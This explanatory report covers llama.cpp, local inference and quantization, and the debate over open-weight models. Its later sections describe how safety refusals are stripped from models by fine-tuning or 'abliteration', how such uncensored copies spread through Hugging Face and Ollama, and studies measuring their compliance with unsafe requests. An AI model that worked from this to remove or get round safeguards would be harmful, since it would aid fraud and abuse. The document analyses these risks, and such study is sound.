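# llama.cpp, ggml.ai and the debate over open-weight AI models

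## How llama.cpp made open-weight models easy to run at home

llama.cpp is free software that runs AI language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, Bulgaria, released the first version on 10 March 2023. Many of the best-known apps for running a model without an account at an AI company now rely on it. In February 2026 the team of ggml.ai, the company behind the project, joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

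llama.cpp affects the dispute over whether AI developers should publish their models for anyone to download. Supporters value privacy, research and independence from a few large companies. Critics, many of them safety researchers, worry that a developer cannot supervise or recall a model it has given away. Running a reasonably good model once required several data-centre chips costing $8,000 or more each, so the dispute was mainly about what well-funded organisations might do. llama.cpp made it also about what anyone with a decent laptop might do.

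### Weights, runtimes and APIs

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds. To write an answer, a computer runs the user's text through a long series of multiplications with the weights to score every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model is called inference. The program that loads the weights and does the calculations is called a runtime, and llama.cpp is one of several.

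Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Users reach those models through a chat website or an API, which lets software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are also public. Most people get the file from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts weights. They can then run the model entirely on their own machine, which is called local inference, without sending any requests to the developer. The llama.cpp website advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits."

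### How much memory a model needs

Memory is the main obstacle to local inference. A runtime needs the model's weights in the computer's main memory or on its graphics card because it reads them for every token. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 14 GB. A laptop with 16 GB of memory would have almost nothing left for anything else. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 3.5 GB.

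Quantizing a model to four bits makes its weights less precise, because four bits can represent only sixteen values and every weight must be rounded to one of them. To keep the errors small, llama.cpp divides the weights into short blocks and gives each block its own scaling factor, so the sixteen values are closer together in blocks where the weights are small. The factors also take up space. In one of the project's older 4-bit formats, 32 weights share a 16-bit factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. People who quantize models also tend to leave the most sensitive parts at higher precision, and a "7B" model seldom has exactly seven billion weights.

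Real files are therefore somewhat larger than the sum. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) gave a size of 4 GB for the 7B version of LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model. A 7B version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is a 4.7 GB download in Ollama, a popular app for running models locally.

A laptop can run a model fast enough for a single user because the speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip reads memory. The chip must fetch the weights again for each token, which takes longer than the calculations. In a 2023 comment that Willison reproduces in *28 posts tagged “llama-cpp”*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the M2 chip in a MacBook with the A100, a data-centre chip. The A100 does about 200 times as many calculations per second but reads memory only about 20 times as fast, so the laptop is about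 20 times slower, which is bearable. Quantization also helps, because a file a quarter of the size takes about a quarter of the time to read.

A more current case is Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On Hugging Face, bartowski, in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, puts its size at 28 billion weights and offers it in 27 versions, all made with llama.cpp. Five of them show the range:

| Nominal bits per weight | 28 billion weights × bits | Actual file | bartowski's description |
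|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 GB | 54.66 GB | full weights |
| 8 | 28 GB | 29.12 GB | extremely high quality, more than most need |
| 6 | 21 GB | 23.46 GB | near perfect |
| 4 | 14 GB | 17.77 GB | good, the default for most uses |
| 2 | 7 GB | 9.39 GB | very low quality |

The 4-bit file averages about five bits per weight. leok7v's *Model Card for Qwen3.8-27B (GGUF, with vision)* shows that another 4-bit version of the same model mixes 4-, 5-, 6- and 8-bit pieces, with some sensitive parts still at 32 bits. *Qwen3.8 27B MagicQuant GGUF* explains that the label refers to a size band. The file with bartowski's 4-bit label in that release is 2 GB smaller than bartowski's own. The release reports that this smaller file's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is only 0.25% higher than the 16-bit original's. That figure is an average over a sample of text and could hide larger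 losses on long calculations or code.

According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a 4-bit version of the model needs 17 to 19 GB of total memory, which a good gaming PC or a well-equipped Mac has. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) reports running the model's predecessor from a 16.8 GB file at about 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

The largest models are still hard to run at home. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model in the world when its weights came out in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). At 16 bits per weight, it would need 5.6 TB. The download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or only about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already made the saving that lets smaller models fit.

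*llamafile v0.10.5*, a release post from Mozilla.ai, describes a more heavily compressed 27B model that takes up about 6 GB because each weight can be only −1, 0 or +1. Kimi K3 would still need about 550 GB with the same compression. It uses only about 50 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces computation but not storage, since the next token may need different weights. The compatible Dell machine on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page is a data-centre server. Most people who want to use the model without going through Moonshot will have to rent it from another provider, and seven were soon offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter.

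### From a MacBook experiment to Hugging Face

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who accepted its terms, and within days someone had posted a link to an unofficial download. The files were of little use to most people because Meta's own code required NVIDIA hardware, as Willison (2026) recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. Gerganov had already rewritten Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, in C++, and now did the same for LLaMA. In the first project description, *llama.cpp*, Gerganov (2023) wrote that the main goal was "to run the model using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Another early version, llama.cpp's *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, warned that he had "hacked" the program together "in an evening" for educational purposes and that the results might be completely wrong.

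Willison published his essay the next day, after running the 7B model on his laptop overnight and the 13B model in the morning. Meta claimed that the 13B model outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on most benchmarks. Willison had expected to wait years before he could run a model that capable on his own hardware. He compared the moment to August 2022, when the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, let people make pictures on their own machines and set off a burst of tinkering.

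He also expected harms including spam, automated romance scams and automated radicalization. He wrote that companies like OpenAI had supplied a "thin layer of defence" through their limited control over how people used the models, but that with local inference "even those controls are gone". He thought the priority should be to find constructive uses for the software, since it was "not going to be un-invented", and he did not conclude that anyone should have held it back. This is an enthusiast's first impression, with no evidence yet of actual misuse, but it already contains both sides of the later dispute.

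Within days, other programmers had the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At the Pi's speed, a paragraph of a hundred tokens takes about 17 minutes. That was too slow for practical work, but speed had become a bigger obstacle than the price of hardware.

A common file format helped the software spread. GGUF, which replaced an earlier format from the same project, stores a model's weights and the information needed to run them in one file. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered models on Hugging Face, notes that GGUF suits consumer hardware because of memory mapping, in which the operating system loads parts of the file from disk as the program needs them. A computer whose graphics card has too little memory for a model can also use its ordinary memory,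 though the model runs more slowly. Volunteers such as bartowski convert new models to GGUF for others to download. The Qwen3.8 page alone showed about 55,000 downloads in a month, though one person can account for several.

Many people use llama.cpp only through LM Studio or Ollama, which handle the downloading and settings for them. Ollama said in a July 2026 funding announcement, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Blog · Ollama*, that it was serving 8.9 million developers.

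Ollama's dependence on llama.cpp has changed twice. It relied on llama.cpp to support models until May 2025, when Ollama (2025) announced its own engine. The company found llama.cpp awkward for models that handle both images and text. The new engine still used ggml, the library of mathematical operations underneath llama.cpp. In June 2026, Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced a return to llama.cpp for running GGUF models in version 0.30, alongside a separate engine for Macs based on MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. GGUF models are most of what Ollama's users download, according to InsiderLLM's *Ollama quietly changed how your Mac runs models* (2026), so Ollama again depends heavily, though not entirely, on llama.cpp. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) show that Ollama was still updating llama.cpp in November 2026, but also added a new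 model, Inkling 2 Mini, that at first ran only on the MLX engine.

On 20 February 2026, Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) announced that Gerganov and the team were joining the company "to keep future AI open". One stated aim is to integrate llama.cpp more closely with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most developers use to define their models, so that new models might work in llama.cpp from the day they are released. Another is to make local models easier for casual users and llama.cpp "ubiquitous". Willison welcomed the move, citing Hugging Face's record with Transformers. The company that hosts most open weights now also employs the people who maintain the main software for running them at home.

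Gerganov's recent remarks are more modest than the announcement. Willison's *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”* quotes two from 2026. In March Gerganov warned that a coding task given to a local model passes through a long chain of components by different authors, and that whatever users observe is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". In June he wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half, for "small mundane tasks", and found it very capable. The project's website, by contrast, carries the line "Run frontier AI entirely on your machine". This is an overstatement, since a model like Kimi K3 will not fit on a home computer.

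### What llama.cpp does not do, and what could replace it

llama.cpp loads weights and runs them, and it includes tools for quantizing them. The models come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, which train them and decide whether to publish the weights. ggml.ai does upload compressed copies of other developers' models, for instance *Qwen3-4B-GGUF*, which takes 8.05 GB at 16 bits and 2.5 GB at 4. But llama.cpp does not settle what a model will refuse to do. People who make uncensored models, open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, normally finish that work before anyone converts the result to GGUF. The runtime then treats the altered file like any other.

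Other runtimes can also run open-weight models. Alibaba's description of Qwen3.6-27B, which Mirai reproduces, lists Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. vLLM and SGLang work best when serving many users from powerful graphics cards. On Apple's home machines, llama.cpp's closest rival is MLX. *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini* (Lewis, 2026) describes running a 35-billion-weight model on a 48 GB desktop with an MLX server and without llama.cpp. Lewis runs the model locally to avoid the usage limits, price changes and privacy risks of hosted models.

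The effect of not having llama.cpp depends on the date. In March 2023 it let people without NVIDIA hardware run LLaMA, and Willison credits it with starting the local-model movement. Someone else might have written a similar program within months, since the method was no secret, but nobody can check that. If llama.cpp disappeared now, many Mac owners could move to MLX and many owners of large NVIDIA cards to vLLM. People with older or unusual machines would be worst off. llama.cpp's *LLM inference in C/C++* lists support for processors from ordinary Intel-type chips to the less common RISC-V, with no other software required. Apps such as Ollama would have to rebuild much of their model support. Weights already public would stay public, though, and restricting this one runtime would do little to stop a determined user from running them.

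## What developers can no longer see or switch off

An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers handles every request to it, and most of its safeguards depend on that. The company isn't involved when someone runs a model on their own computer. Someone who wants a model to write an email that poses as an employer's IT department and asks staff to re-enter their passwords therefore faces different obstacles depending on where the model runs.

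### One request by two routes

To use an API, a person needs an account, usually with an email address and a payment card. The account's key identifies the sender of each request, and the provider can limit how many requests a key sends per minute. A filter, often a smaller model, may score the text for signs of fraud and block it before it reaches the main model. Providers also commonly keep logs for some time. Only someone with those logs could notice that a user had requested five hundred fraudulent-looking emails in an afternoon, each naming a different employer. That pattern looks like a crime, whereas a single email might be for a security-training course.

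If the request gets through, the model's training may lead it to refuse. If it writes the email anyway, a second filter can check the answer on its way back. If staff later decide the customer is a fraudster, they can close the account. They can also tighten the filters, retrain the model or withdraw it, and the change reaches every customer at once. Providers differ in how much of this they do.

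On a home computer, the same person downloads a GGUF file and types the request into an app built on llama.cpp, without needing an account or a key. The computer generates the email itself, with the internet connection off if the user prefers. Any log is stored on the user's own disk. The only safeguard in the download is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which is part of the weights and which people can remove.

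| Control | Through the developer's API | Downloaded weights, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Account and rate limit | Yes | No |
| Filter on requests | Yes | Only if the user adds one |
| Logs that the developer can read | Yes | No |
| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes, until someone alters the weights |
| Filter on answers | Yes | Only if the user adds one |
| Ban on a user | Yes | No |
| Fix for a flaw | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches users who choose to download it |
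| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | Can stop new downloads, but not existing copies |

The person who runs a model is often not the person typing into it, so filters that the operator adds can be useful. A hospital that runs an open-weight model for its staff can log and filter as strictly as any AI company, and may do it better because it knows what its staff need. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of a therapy chatbot. Its builder can add filters for harmful mental-health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might never think of. Running a model locally leaves these controls to the operator, and a fraudster working alone on a laptop has no reason to use them.

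### What monitoring catches and misses

In a comment submitted for NTIA's report, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and to disrupt their operations. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware, "never interacting with the original developer".

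This description of how local inference works is hard to dispute, and NTIA agreed that running models locally limits a developer's ability to monitor misuse. But it also pointed out that these hackers had chosen closed models. Adversaries might therefore keep using closed models even when open-weight ones are available.

Two things weaken that reply. The best open-weight models of early 2024 were well behind GPT-4, so the hackers may have accepted some risk of detection in return for better help. Attackers have less reason to accept that risk as the gap narrows. The evidence also comes entirely from accounts that OpenAI could see. It would not include a group that had run a local model from the start, so it cannot show what share of attackers prefer closed models.

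Some state-linked operators have kept using hosted models. In October 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. By then people could run models far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo at home. Perhaps these operators found ChatGPT more convenient, or did not expect to be caught. Local use by such groups would come to light only by other means, such as a seized computer or malware containing a model's files. A shortage of public cases would therefore be poor evidence that attackers are not running models locally.

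In its 2024 comment to NTIA, Hugging Face argued that state attackers don't need open weights and would probably prefer to build their own models. That may be true of a major intelligence agency, but it fits less well with OpenAI's case, in which state-linked groups were using somebody else's model.

Hugging Face's argument is stronger on the weaknesses of API monitoring. It wrote that users can easily get around blocks, and that false alarms can lock out researchers acting in good faith. Monitoring has also failed in well-known cases. NTIA noted that the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 were made with a closed model. Hugging Face cited the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which banned an account blamed for a fake recording of President Biden. The ban could keep that account from making more recordings, but the fake was already circulating.

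The value of an API's filters also depends on the kind of misuse. Hugging Face argued that open weights are riskier than an API only if, among other conditions, software can easily recognise malicious content and the safeguards withstand simple tricks. Code is hard to filter because a program that encrypts every file on a disk could be ransomware or part of a backup tool, and a filter that sees only the code may not be able to tell which. Logs help when the abuse is repetitive, as with the five hundred emails, but much less when someone asks a single ambiguous question.

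Even so, bans give developers some control, although users can get around them. A banned user has to open a new account, find another payment card and hope that the new requests are not recognised as similar to the old ones. Someone running a model locally has to do none of this. In 2024 OpenAI itself thought the difference had "limited consequences", since it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky. That judgement was about the models of the time, and by June 2026 the US government considered two hosted models sensitive enough to put under export controls.

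### Taking a model back

A developer that discovers misuse or a dangerous flaw may want to withdraw its model. Meta tried to do so in 2023 after the leak of LLaMA, which it had licensed only for non-commercial research. A link to a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop soon reported that the model was easy to get through various torrents. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, 4chan users were already claiming to run it on their own machines.

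On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. Gerganov released llama.cpp four days later. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub, the code-sharing site, a copyright notice about a project called llama-dl. GitHub took down the project and all the copies that other users had made of it, 403 repositories in total. The project offered a script that downloaded the weights from another site, so deleting it did not remove the weights.

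GitHub reversed even that removal after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, reported no sign of further legal action by Meta. The takedown requests probably made LLaMA harder to find for a few weeks and may have put off businesses that did not want to build on leaked files, but they did not get the model back from anyone who already had it. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed many commercial uses, which left little to enforce.

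Other developers have given up the option on purpose. NTIA mentions Mistral AI, a French company that released its Mixtral 8x7B model by torrent. Releasing a model this way also makes it harder to warn users. A hub can at least put a notice on the model's page, but Hugging Face observed that anyone who wants to update or remove a model shared by torrent often has to reach its users through some other channel.

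Anthropic's experience in June 2026 was almost the reverse. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's (2026) *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

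The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but people who already had a copy could have kept using it.

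The episode shows that a company can quickly withdraw a hosted model. It is weaker evidence of whether companies will choose to withdraw a model when they should, since Anthropic acted under a government order that it called a misunderstanding. Withdrawal is a less useful safeguard if the company loses money by doing it, and Hugging Face had warned in 2024 that a company may be reluctant to delete a model built into a popular product.

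A developer that publishes weights has to do its safety work before release. OpenAI recommended testing an open-weight model after modifying it in ways a malicious user plausibly could, including by training it further on harmful material. If a model poses severe risks, the developer could warn operators of critical infrastructure early enough for them to prepare before a wide release. These steps can reduce the damage, but they rely on the developer predicting how people will use the model. A developer that offers its model through an API can also learn from how people use it.

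### What the user gains

Advocates of open weights consider it a benefit that the developer cannot see what users do. Hugging Face argued that the privacy risks of using AI models come chiefly from APIs that store what people type. It noted that an Italian regulator had banned ChatGPT because it found no legal basis for OpenAI's collection of personal data. With a local model, a doctor can summarise patient notes, or a bank can check its accounts, without sending anything to an outside company. NTIA agreed, and named health care and finance as industries where this matters.

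Hugging Face went further and wrote that local hosting takes care of "any privacy and sensitive information concerns". That is too strong, because someone can steal the laptop or infect it with malware, and a local model connected to a web-search tool still sends queries over the internet. But one fewer company holds the data, and there is no large store of users' conversations for an intruder to find or a court to demand.

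The other benefit is continuity, because a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. API customers depend on the provider's servers, and Hugging Face pointed out that a provider can change the underlying model at any time. A researcher who wants to repeat last year's experiment may find that the model is gone.

Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026 that a government can cut them off as well. Access came back, but in October Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argued that open-weight models would help give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". TechRadar listed Meta, IBM and Perplexity among the other signatories and reported that OpenAI had since added its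 support, while Anthropic and Google were missing. Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services that customers use to run such models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

A business that lost Fable 5 could have kept working by switching to a model on its own machines, but that model probably wouldn't have been as good, and Anthropic's older models were still running. The case for a local copy is strongest when a mid-sized model can do the job and either the work is sensitive or a shutdown would be very damaging.

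Privacy and continuity also protect the person writing the fake IT email. A runtime cannot distinguish a doctor from a fraudster, and a developer that could watch one could watch both. Neither side has a technical solution. They disagree about how many users are like the doctor and how many are like the fraudster, and about how much harm the fraudster can do with a given model.

### When "local" means a rented server

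Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 send their requests to a company that hosts it rather than run it on their own computers. That company can require an account, keep logs, filter requests and ban customers, just as OpenAI can. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A court or regulator can find a data centre much more easily than a laptop. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

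This oversight is weaker than the developer's own. A company that sells access to a ready-made model handles the text of each request, while one that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use but does not normally read what they type. Hugging Face warned that some uses of cloud computing violate the spirit of a provider's terms and are hard to detect. Competition weakens the control further, because a customer banned by one host of Kimi K3 can try another, and neither host has to tell Moonshot.

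NTIA observed in 2024 that better training methods were letting small models match older, larger ones. A task that needs a rented server this year may therefore run on a gaming PC in a year or two, where neither the model's developer nor a hosting company can see it.

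## How models without safety training are copied and used

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, and many changes have nothing to do with refusals. A fine-tuned model is one that someone has trained further, for example to summarise contracts or answer in Welsh. It may still refuse harmful requests much as before, although the extra training can accidentally weaken its refusals.

The makers of uncensored models remove refusals either by training a model further on examples in which it complies or by editing its weights directly. Models edited directly are called "abliterated". Despite the name, many uncensored models still refuse some requests.

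Users can also jailbreak an unaltered model by wording a prompt so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that a provider can patch a hosted model against such prompts. An uncensored model complies without them, as does every copy of it.

### From altered model to app

Most people who alter models leave it to others to compress them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs, traced models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found at least 1,055 accounts that published altered models and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published altered models also published compressed copies.

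Several people typically modify or copy a model. One uploads an altered version at full size. Another, often at a user's request, quantizes it into a GGUF file small enough to run on a home computer and uploads that under a separate account. Someone may also add a copy to Ollama's registry, from which the Ollama app downloads models by name, so an app developer only has to put that name in the code. These people don't need to know one another, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate.

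The study counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Some originals are copied far more often. For example, other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 models, or about nine for each. Copying is more concentrated than altering. Of the accounts that altered models, 61% published just one, whereas three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The busiest of the three takes requests in public and has automated much of the work. Another converts open-weight models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small share of its output.

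One commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker. Volunteers then published 73 copies of it through the same accounts they use for hobbyists' models.

### Three counts and one test

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a Drexel University study from October 2025, found 8,608 repositories of uncensored models (each a model's page and files) belonging to 1,303 accounts.

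| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total | Small copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | 8,647 compressed |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 | 4,609 with GGUF files |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately altered models and copies of them | 11,635 | 8,164 compressed |

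Lin and colleagues reached almost the same total as 10a Labs with data that ended eight months earlier, partly because their definition was wider. They included models that had never had any safety training, such as early releases from 2022, while 10a Labs counted only deliberately altered models and excluded those published before 2024. Their software also used a model's ancestry, so it could label a model uncensored if its maker had trained it on a dataset known to contain harmful material, even when the model's page didn't indicate this. The Drexel study searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", so it will have missed models whose names didn't include such words and probably caught some harmless role-play models. All three totals include many copies of the same model.

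Even the largest total is a tiny fraction of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face at the time. The repositories in the Drexel study had a combined 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model.

The Drexel study also tested whether the label was accurate by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, all small enough to run on high-end home hardware. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. For requests in the "harmful instructions" category, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Model size made little difference, and the second most compliant model was a 5-bit GGUF file, so shrinking a model does not bring its refusals back.

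GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with the author on 299 of the 300 he also graded by hand. The requests are therefore a bigger concern than the grading. Several were unsafe only under Chinese rules, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Partial answers also counted as compliance. The test measured whether a model would try to help, so a phishing script could count even if it would fool nobody.

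### What people build with them

10a Labs then searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless. "Ambiguous" seems too harsh a label for a document tool whose instructions merely recommend an uncensored model.

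Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub projects by hand. They judged 14 of 229 applications malicious, or about 6%, and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Some of the difference from 10a Labs' 25% may come from the later date of the 10a Labs data, but the two teams also used different criteria. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by one AI classifier and didn't check the results against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown and the 25% is a rough estimate at best.

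Growth in new applications sped up in mid-2025, before the surge in uncensored models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when software that automated the alteration came into use, and about 338 a month after that.

10a Labs links the earlier growth to Ollama's registry, which was maturing at the time. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry offers it by name. This suggests that how easily a model can be run matters more than how many models are available.

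This is still only a correlation. AI coding assistants improved quickly in 2025 and made every kind of app easier to write. The study does not compare apps built on uncensored models with ordinary apps built on local models. If the ordinary apps multiplied just as fast, the growth in uncensored ones may have been part of a general increase.

The Drexel study's download figures appear to understate the use of small, quantized copies. Quantized versions made up 47.5% of the repositories it could classify but only 10.1% of downloads, yet the account that 10a Labs ranks first for compressed copies had 21.5% of all downloads in the Drexel data. The study inferred quantization from labels, without opening the files, and treated many unlabelled models as full size. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's registry.

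None of these studies counts the people who use uncensored models or measures the harm they do with them. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, partly because a rented server may download it again each time it starts. An application on GitHub may have no users, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) between them, an average of about seven each. Lin and colleagues found one erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, but it was a website, so its operator could have monitored them. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums that promoted or recommended uncensored models, some with instructions for running them locally. Criminals are interested in these models, but none of the three studies traces a fraud or cyberattack to a model running on somebody's own computer.

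### Why people want a model that does not refuse

Penligent, a security company, complains that people often reduce the demand for uncensored models to "a desire for prohibited content" and overlook practical reasons, such as security testing. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs the same attack code as a criminal, and a model given only the request may refuse both. Penligent describes an arrangement in which the model refuses little and the surrounding application enforces the limits, though it warns that this takes serious security engineering. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the problem it describes is real.

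Makers of uncensored models advertise other uses. Lin and colleagues found 2,369 models whose pages mentioned adult storytelling, 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity and 390 that mentioned medical advice or anatomy. They list all three as "malicious functionalities", which is too broad, because a novelist may want a convincing murderer or an explicit love scene, and a nurse may have a blunt question about overdoses. But the study also describes a role-play service where users tried to get round a ban on sexual content involving children, so the category includes serious abuse as well as lawful fiction.

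Researchers who study harmful output need models that will produce it. Lin and colleagues, for example, compiled uncensored models' answers into a benchmark for later safety work. Some refusals also protect nobody, and a user in Taipei who is refused a poem about Taiwan's sovereignty may reasonably regard that as political censorship. The Drexel study suggests that fewer people would feel they needed a fully uncensored model if models adapted to the values of different communities or users.

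These are good reasons for a model to refuse less in a particular field, but weaker reasons for a model that will help anyone with anything. Today, security testers and fraudsters both get roughly the second kind from a model hub.

### Taking copies down

Hugging Face is the obvious place to intervene. Its content policy dates from April 2025 and had not changed by August 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and close accounts. Another page in the archive, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, quotes rules against hate speech, harassment, terrorist content and sexual content made without consent. The policy also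 restricts content that generates malicious code, and Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as the technology advances.

None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes mentions uncensored models. Most cover particular kinds of harmful content, and none clearly covers a general-purpose model that simply no longer refuses requests. The closest is the duty to minimise risk before uploading, which could rule out many altered models if read strictly.

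Hugging Face appears to enforce its rules lightly. Lin and colleagues found that it relies on users to report problems, and that only 16.5% of the uncensored models in their study carried a "not for all audiences" tag. They treat the tag as a finding that the model breaks the rules, but Hugging Face describes it more mildly, as a warning that visitors can dismiss by clicking "View Content".

Deleting a model does not delete copies of it hosted elsewhere. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account with the second-most compressed copies (936) disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs did not establish whether Hugging Face or the owner deleted them. It reports that downstream copies persist but does not say how many. Lin and colleagues had already found that 33% of the uncensored models they studied were also on at least one of five other hubs. Two of those hubs promised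 improvements after hearing about the findings.

Image models are a larger example. Civitai, a hub for image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after changing its rules in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found thousands of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face, even though they broke a much clearer rule than a text model that answers everything does.

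But 10a Labs also calls the copying accounts the "narrowest point" in the chain. In the Drexel data, the top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads. If they stopped handling uncensored models, someone who wanted one might have to search harder or convert it themselves, which would put off some casual users. A determined user could still convert an original with llama.cpp's free tools, and a new account could automate the job as the old ones did. Closing the accounts altogether would also remove the ordinary models they convert.

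Applications may be a better target than model weights because their purpose is easier to see. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed to make child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed. A program advertised as a malware generator shows its maker's intentions far more clearly than a file of weights does. Removing such a program would inconvenience people who rely on ready-made tools, but they could still type the same request into an ordinary chat app.

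### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers could also depend less on refusals by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has and can use once the wrapper is removed. If the developer had filtered out texts about dangerous viruses before training, for example, an uncensored version could reveal less about them.

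In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some with filtered data. The simpler filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

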